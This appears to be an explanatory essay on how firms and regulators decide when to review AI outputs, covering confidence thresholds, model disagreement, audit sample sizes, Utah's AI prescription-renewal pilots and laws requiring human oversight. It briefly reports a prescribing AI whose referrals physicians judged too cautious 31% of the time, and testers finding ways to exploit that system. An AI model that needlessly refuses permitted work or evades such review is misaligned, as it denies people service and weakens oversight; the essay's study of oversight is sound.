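Comparisons at a single target are also noisy. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to whether its answers were correct, but meeting the target required review of 61.9% of Qwen's cases and 33.9% of MiniMax's. Systems tend to repeat a few confidence values, so a small change in the threshold can send a large group of cases to review. Gemini 3.1 Pro used just five values and could meet the target only if a clinician reviewed every case.

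The main weakness of this method is that it misses confident errors. The published figures imply that about 16% of the verdicts accepted without review at Sonnet 5's threshold were wrong, and that these errors would make up nearly four fifths of those left after review. A stricter threshold catches more of them but soon sends almost everything to a person. For a target of 85%, every system would have needed review in more than 90% of cases.

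A threshold that works for one kind of task may fail for another. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested AI models at choosing the better of two answers. One model, Qwen3.8 27B, was wrong in 1.9% of its confident choices on one benchmark but 19.2% on another. A firm therefore has to set its threshold using cases of the same kind with known answers. A larger set of these cases can recover its cost by reducing how many cases go to a stronger model. In the same paper, the median share sent to a stronger model fell from 32% to 13% when the number of known cases rose from 96 to 384. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) treats these expert-checked cases as a cost of automation and derives how many a firm needs to control the error rate of the answers it releases.

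### Disagreement between models

A firm can also ask a second AI the same questions and have a person review the cases where the answers differ. Suppose two AIs each get 10 of 1,000 answers wrong, and they give the same wrong answer on three questions. They then disagree on 14 questions, and the first AI is wrong on seven of them. In the running example, reviewing those 14 gains $280 each, or $3,920 in total, almost three times as much as the flag described above.

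The method fails when the models share their errors. If nine of the ten wrong answers were the same, the models would disagree on only two questions, and reviewing those two would gain $560. The Polish study had eight cases that all five AI systems misdiagnosed, and comparing their answers would have exposed a problem only if the wrong diagnoses differed.

Disagreement is also harder to define for long documents than for a single answer, such as the tax somebody owes, because two AIs will never write the same brief. A second AI can instead judge the first one's work. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) did this for two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas, and used the judge's verdicts to decide which formulas people should check first. Formulas with uncertain verdicts were the least accurate, followed by rejected ones. People needed to check approved formulas only if they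 had time.

The paper recommends that a person always review a formula when software could not read the judge's verdict, because an unreadable verdict gives no information about whether the formula is right. Missing confidence scores raise a similar problem. Lonkar argues that a firm should record a missing score as unavailable and decide in advance how to handle it. Sending these cases to a person seems the safest default, and it adds little work if they are rare. In the clinical audits, only eight of 12,000 runs produced no confidence score.

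### The stakes of the case

An AI's confidence and its agreement with other models may show where an error is likely, but not how much harm it would do. Suppose one output has a 7% chance of containing an error that would cost $1,000, and another has a 0.2% chance of containing one that would cost $100,000. If a false override costs $1,000 in both cases, reviewing the first gains $13.40 and reviewing the second gains about $90. A reviewer with time for only one should choose the second, even though it is less likely to be wrong.

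A firm can choose which outputs to review by their stakes only if it knows the stakes beforehand. It usually knows whether a document is a court filing or an internal memo, but it may not know that somebody will later rely on a minor figure in the memo. If managers label every output as high-stakes to be safe, the label no longer helps reviewers choose.

### Random samples

Random samples catch few errors, but they are the best way to measure how many errors the other methods miss. A reviewer who checks 5% of the 900 unflagged outputs in the example reads 45 outputs and can expect to encounter an error in about one of every seven such samples. If she reviewed the sample in the usual way, wrongly overriding some correct outputs, it would lose about $1,260, nearly as much as the $1,340 gained from reviewing the flagged outputs. If she only recorded suspected errors and changed nothing until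 somebody confirmed them, the cost would fall to about $450.

A firm that uses AI for several kinds of work has to decide how many outputs of each kind to sample. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, studied a similar problem in surveys, where human answers correct an AI's predictions. If the difficulty of each question is known, the best number of human answers is proportional to

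√(importance × difficulty / cost per answer)

Difficulty means the variation in people's answers that the AI's predictions don't explain. A question that is four times as difficult should get twice as many human answers. Since nobody knows the difficulties in advance, the method estimates them as answers arrive. To match the accuracy of an equal split across questions, it needed up to 22.7% fewer human answers on artificial data, but only up to 4.5% fewer on a real survey with 68 questions. An equal split is a reasonable start unless the kinds of work clearly differ in difficulty. The method estimates averages, so it could help a firm measure error rates but not find individual errors.

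### Automatic checks before the reviewer

Before anyone reads the output, software can remove some errors by looking up each citation, searching the cited case for each quotation and recalculating totals. If an AI erred 1% of the time with the same mix of errors as in the American court cases, and software caught every fabricated citation and false quotation, the error rate would fall to about 0.26%. The remaining errors would be misrepresentations of real cases, which are harder to find, so the reviewer would probably catch a smaller share of them. When software can't find a citation, it should send it to a person instead of deleting it, because databases lack many genuine sources.

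A second AI pass can look for less obvious problems. Sadowski and Chudziak needed only one extra request per tax case to catch most of the contradictions that a model had ignored while calculating the tax. Suppose a check like this stopped 80% of all errors and 4% of correct outputs, and the AI erred 5% of the time. For 1,000 outputs, the results would be:

| | Outputs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
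| Stopped by the check | 78 | 40 | 51% |
| Passed | 922 | 10 | 1.1% |

In the running example, reviewing all 1,000 outputs without the check gains $1,000, while reviewing only the 78 that the check stopped gains about $22,500. Few real checks will do this well, because contradictory facts are only one source of error. Sadowski and Chudziak also used the same model for both steps, so it could make the same mistake in both.

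The information needed to catch an error is often already available. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed attempts by teams of AI agents to complete long tasks. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the attempt failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The paper suggests giving the unused evidence to an independent AI judge. In 31% of the attempts, a problem was flagged but no response removed the error, so a firm also has to make sure somebody acts on its flags. An AI annotated these records, so the percentages are approximate.

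### Errors that leave nothing to flag

Some errors can't be detected from the material the AI sees. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* shows how much this could matter for US food assistance. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the benefits if their over- and underpayments amount to 6% or more of what they issue. Staff can check cases before paying, but don't have time to check them all thoroughly.

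The simulation compares three ways of choosing what to check. In the first, a statistical model ranks cases by their risk of error. In the second, an AI reads every case file and flags specific discrepancies. The third combines the two, with reviewers checking all the AI's flags and then searching the riskiest unflagged cases.

An ordinary check of one part of a case, such as earned income, takes 10 minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting the errors there. Checking a flag takes five minutes, and 80% of flags point to real errors. The detection and correction rates for flags are both 80%, as mentioned earlier. Review costs the state $30 an hour after federal reimbursement.

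On these assumptions, reviewers spend about eight minutes, or $4, checking flags for each error they correct. If only one ordinary check in 20 covered a part with an error, they would spend 400 minutes, or $200, per successful check.

| Method | Jurisdictions brought below 6%, of the 27 that started at or above it |
|---|---|
| AI flags only | 19 |
| Risk ranking only | 25 |
| Both | 26 |

Where both risk ranking and the combined method reached the target, risk ranking typically cost about seven times as much.

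AI flags alone did poorly in states such as Massachusetts, which had too few detectable errors to reach the target. If an applicant never mentions a second job, her documents may contain nothing that contradicts her. The simulation therefore assumes that the AI can't flag unreported income, but that ordinary review has a 50% chance of correcting it, the same as for any other error. That is generous, because a reviewer with 10 minutes would have to question the applicant or find another record that mentions the job.

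How well AI flags work alone depends heavily on which errors the AI can detect. The number of jurisdictions below 6% ranged from 14, when the AI could detect fewer kinds of error, to all 27, when it could also detect unreported income. The combined method brought 25 to 27 below 6%. Nobody has yet shown that an AI can flag errors this well in real case files, and the simulation doesn't account for reviewers who change correct payments to incorrect ones.

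### Sending people the cases they do better

An uncertain AI answer is worth sending to a person only if that person is likely to do better. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) presents a method for measuring directly whether they would. Members of the public judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each one was. The researchers adjusted these estimates so that, for example, 81% of the statements rated 81% likely to be true were in fact true.

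They then measured how often people were right when they saw each probability. At 81%, people were right about 79% of the time, so they would have done better to follow the AI. At 57%, they were right about 64% of the time and beat the AI by seven points. People did worse than the AI when the AI's estimate was below 33% or above 69%, so the best policy was to let the AI decide those cases and give people the rest.

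A second experiment tested this policy against simpler ones:

| Who decides | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | none |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

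Having people judge only the uncertain statements and leaving the rest to the AI beat AI alone by 1.6 percentage points, and took less than half as much human time as having people judge all of them. Showing people the AI's estimates for the uncertain statements made almost no difference, so nearly all the benefit came from choosing which statements to give them.

The benefit may not last as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues used their measurements to estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would still give people a substantial, though much smaller, share of the statements, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than AI alone. The method ignores the cost of people's time, so an employer who has to pay for it would probably stop using people before AI reached that level.

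These participants were members of the public forming their own judgements, not professionals reviewing finished work. A law firm could use the same method, but it would have to measure its own lawyers' accuracy at each level of AI confidence.

### One radiologist or two

The MASAI trial in Sweden used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening in which AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. In the AI group, mammograms that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one.

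Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group than under ordinary screening. The radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under ordinary screening, and recalled 2.1% of women instead of 1.9%. They also saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the improvement came from assigning readers by risk.

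If the AI had wrongly given many cancers low scores, more women in the AI group would probably have been diagnosed with cancer between screenings. A follow-up in *The Lancet* in 2026 found 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse. Because at least one radiologist still read every scan, these results support dropping the second reader on low-risk scans but not both readers.

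## What must be shown before review is withdrawn?

Before an employer stops reviewing an AI's work, it should show that the AI's error rate is below the break-even rate. In the running example, where the break-even rate is 4.8%, an error-free audit of 61 outputs would be enough. In the high-stakes version, where it is 0.05%, the audit would need to cover about 6,000 outputs without finding an error. Regulators who have allowed AI to work with less review have rarely set a standard this exact. Some laws require a person to be involved however accurate the AI is.

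### How many outputs to audit

If an AI gets a share p of its outputs wrong, the chance that n random outputs contain no errors is (1 − p)^n. An employer that finds no errors can be 95% confident that p is below the rate at which this chance would be 5%. To show that p is below some rate r, it therefore needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r), or about 3 / r

clean outputs. Lijo applies this to his example of a reviewer who should stop checking when the AI's error rate falls below 0.85%.

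| | Break-even error rate | Clean outputs needed | Clean outputs needed if auditors catch 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 4.8% | 61 | 102 |
| Lijo's example | 0.85% | 352 | 588 |
| High stakes | 0.05% | about 6,000 | about 10,000 |

The last column matters because auditors miss errors too. If they catch 60% of errors and find none in 61 outputs, they have shown only that the errors they can catch occur in fewer than 4.8% of outputs. The limit on the true error rate is 4.8% divided by 0.6, or 8%. This assumes that they miss errors at random. More audits won't help if the auditors never notice a certain kind of error, such as a missing authority in a brief.

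A good AI can easily fail such a test. One that errs 1% of the time is well below the break-even rate of 4.8%, but it has a 46% chance of making at least one error in 61 outputs. The employer can allow for one error by auditing 97 outputs instead, or about 9,500 in the high-stakes case, but has to choose the sample size in advance. If the employer started again after every error, an AI that erred 4.8% of the time would produce a run of 61 clean outputs after about 400 outputs on average.

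A large audit also takes time. A firm that produces 1,000 outputs a month would need six months to audit 6,000, and its supplier might have replaced the model by then. For small firms with a lot at stake, it may be impractical to prove that review is unnecessary, even if that is true.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has published an unusually detailed plan for withdrawing review in stages. Since January 2026, an AI made by Doctronic has handled patients' requests in the state to renew existing prescriptions. It checks the patient's identity and prescription, asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health, then recommends a renewal or refers the case to a physician. State and federal law don't technically allow this. Utah officials waived the requirements, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated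 Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Doctronic's case for the pilot rested partly on a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study. Diagnosing a new complaint is also a different task from renewing a prescription.

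Under the agreement, physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. They then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Utah has since approved similar schedules for August AI, which will also renew prescriptions, and Nolla Health, whose app can write first prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. Hindustan Times' *Utah tests AI prescribing, should India pay attention?* gives August AI's schedule, and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) gives Nolla's.

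| | Doctronic | August AI | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 refills | First 100 patients |
| Reviewed after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 refills | Next 400 patients |
| Checked from then on | 5–10% a month | At least 5% in each drug class | At least 10% a month |
| Highest likely error rate if the first phase finds no errors | 1.2% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
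| Highest likely error rate if the first two phases find none | 0.24% | 0.24% | 0.6% |

The last two rows apply the audit formula and count one prescription per patient. They assume that the reviewing physicians catch every error and that the AI doesn't change between phases.

Doctronic's agreement contains no such limits. It requires the company to measure, among other things, how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum rate. The state told its medical licensing board that the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" in each phase before starting the next (Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026)). Without a pass mark, officials will have to decide what "consistent safety" means after they have seen the results.

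Other safeguards limit the harm an error could do. Doctronic's AI can't renew controlled substances, change a treatment or start a new one. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any time, and the state can cancel the pilot. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company also left out all injectable drugs.

### What the Utah results show

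In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. A second physician reviewed those cases. In 97% of all the recommended renewals, at least one physician considered renewal appropriate.

The 97% is generous, because a second opinion on disputed cases can only raise the rate of agreement. Some of the renewals the first physician approved may also have been wrong, but the published results mention no second opinion on those. A fairer test would also send the second physician a random sample of approved renewals, without telling her what the first one decided.

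The sample was also small. If physicians had reviewed 200 recommended renewals, for example, and six had remained in dispute, the true rate of disputed renewals could be almost 6%. A dispute is not necessarily an error, since a physician who asks for a blood test may be more cautious than her colleagues. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, although the state has begun an independent review.

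The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered the referral too cautious 31% of the time. The state welcomed this caution in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might well improve it, but the cases reviewed before the change would be weaker evidence about the AI that patients use.

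About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, adds that the disagreements analysed so far carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk, and that outside testers had found ways a hostile user might exploit the system. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. These early results are reassuring, but physicians were still approving every renewal, so the results can't show what would happen without physician review.

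Eleven of the licensing board's 14 members called on April 20 for the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing everything, but it later dropped two drugs from the list and set up a working group with the board. A physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews in Nolla's pilot. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state is also bringing in third-party evaluators. Both changes make it less likely that a company will be the only judge of its own AI.

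In October 2026, a physician still had to approve every renewal that Doctronic's AI recommended, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). So although Utah has planned how to withdraw review, it hasn't yet done so for Doctronic.

If it does, the monthly samples may be slow to detect a problem. Suppose the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% of them are wrong. A 5% sample has a 39% chance of including at least one wrong renewal, and a 10% sample has a 63% chance, but the physician must also recognise the error.

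### Eye disease, chest X-rays and skin cancer

In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, an AI that screens for diabetic eye disease. It decides from photographs of the retina whether a patient needs to see a specialist, without a clinician interpreting the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Before the trial, the researchers set pass marks of 85% for detecting the disease and 82.5% for clearing patients without it. The AI scored 87.2% and 90.7%.

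Unlike in Utah, the pass marks were fixed in advance, and independent experts established the right answers from more detailed images. But the standard was not especially high, because the AI still missed about one in eight people with the disease. That may be acceptable if many of these patients would otherwise have had no eye examination. A clinic where a specialist already reads every image would need a different comparison before ending her review.

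ChestLink is an AI product designed to report clearly normal chest X-rays and leave the rest to radiologists. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested it on X-rays from 1,529 patients. ChestLink flagged 99.1% of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, whereas the radiologists' original reports had identified only about 72%. It cleared 130 X-rays, ten of which were abnormal.

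About one in 13 of the X-rays that no radiologist would have seen was abnormal, even though the AI missed fewer than 1% of abnormalities. The rate was high because nearly three quarters of the patients in the study had an abnormal X-ray, and it would be much lower where most patients are healthy. An employer should therefore audit the outputs that will go unreviewed, in the setting where it plans to use the AI, rather than rely on a sensitivity figure from elsewhere.

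England has allowed some use of AI before the evidence is complete. In 2025, its National Institute for Health and Care Excellence conditionally recommended DERM, an AI that assesses suspected skin cancers, while the National Health Service collects more data on it. DERM can be set up to discharge patients with harmless lesions without a dermatologist's second reading. Early use gets the technology to patients sooner, but its safety depends on how well discharged patients are followed up, because a missed cancer may not be found for months.

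### A licence for AI

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed in *JAMA* in May 2026 that regulators should license clinical AI somewhat as they license doctors. Their proposal covers AI that makes decisions about care "without per-case clinician review", as quoted by Hodges (2026) in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*. They argue that a shortage of clinicians is creating demand for such systems just as AI is becoming capable of some of the work. According to Penn LDI, the research institute where Bergman is a senior fellow, they think licensing matters most for AI that sets its own goals and carries out plans without supervision.

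The proposal builds on a 2025 paper by Eric Bressman and colleagues. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes how that scheme would work. An AI would first have to pass the equivalent of national board examinations for its intended tasks, then go through a supervised "residency" at accredited centres. Its licence would define which services it could provide, to which patients and with how much autonomy. A federal body would coordinate the standards.

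Utah's pilots already resemble the later steps because they include a supervised period and a narrow list of permitted tasks. A national scheme could add a common examination and a pass mark that the company and the state do not negotiate between themselves.

The comparison with doctors is limited because a company can replace an AI overnight, whereas a medical board can reasonably assume that a doctor who passes her examinations will have roughly the same abilities next month. TechTarget reports a related warning about Utah from Michelle Mello of Stanford, that once a health system has accepted an AI, its maker may be able to change it substantially with much less scrutiny. A licence would have to specify which changes require a new examination.

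John Whyte of the American Medical Association agrees that AI practising medicine alone should meet the same high standards as people, but told the Los Angeles Times that he doesn't think it can. An examination and a residency would test that opinion, but would not by themselves settle when to stop reviewing, because an AI as good as a doctor can pass and still make enough errors to justify a second check.

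### Laws that require a person

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and must stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

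Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which is close to asking whether its net value is positive. Their article doesn't set a minimum catch rate or tell employers to measure one. They warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to do so.

Article 14 also doesn't generally require a person to check every output. Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight of single outputs in real time from oversight of the whole system, in which someone watches for patterns and has the AI corrected or withdrawn. An employer that replaces universal review with random audits moves from the first kind to the second. Whether random audits satisfy the law for a particular high-risk system probably depends on how much harm its errors could do.

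California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. A licensed physician or another qualified professional must make that decision after considering the patient's history and circumstances and the requesting provider's recommendation.

Insurers must periodically review how well the AI performs, but the law doesn't require them to show that their physicians catch its mistakes. A physician who conscientiously considered each case but missed most of the AI's errors could still comply. The law does hold a named professional responsible for refusing care, however accurate the AI is. Lawyers must also verify what they file, no matter how much the AI improves.

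### Checking whether review works

An employer that keeps its reviewers, by choice or because the law requires it, can test them by planting known errors among the outputs they check. If a reviewer normally catches 60% of errors and the employer plants 20 a month, she will catch 12 on average, and seven or fewer only about 2% of the time. A score that low is a good reason to find out what has changed.

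Planted errors may be easier to catch than the AI's own. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper about AI that writes and tests software, Ghanem (2026) suggests dividing the share of the AI's own errors that a checker misses by the share of independently planted errors it misses. A ratio above one means that the checker tends to miss the same things as the AI. If a reviewer misses 40% of planted errors but a regrading of her work shows that she misses 60% of the AI's, the ratio is 1.5. She then catches 40% of the AI's errors, rather than the 60% estimated from planted errors, and the break-even error rate in the running example rises from 4.8% to 7.1%.

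A cheaper warning sign is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change in substance. It equals

override rate = pc + (1 − p)f

so the catch rate can't be higher than the override rate divided by the AI's error rate. If an audit shows that the AI errs 5% of the time but reviewers change only 1% of outputs, they catch at most 20% of its errors, even if every change is right.

A high override rate proves much less. If reviewers change 5% of outputs and the AI errs 5% of the time, they could be correcting every error or none. If they change 8%, at least three of every eight changes are to outputs that were already right. Measuring override precision would show what share of the changes were right. In Utah, physicians questioned 9% of the recommended renewals, but nobody has published an independent estimate of the AI's error rate for comparison.

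These measures can also justify ending a review that doesn't work. If the reviewer in the running example caught only 10% of errors, the break-even error rate would be 25%, and 11 clean outputs would show that the AI's error rate was below that. The employer could then stop paying for that review, but it would have learned very little about whether the AI was safe to use without a better review.
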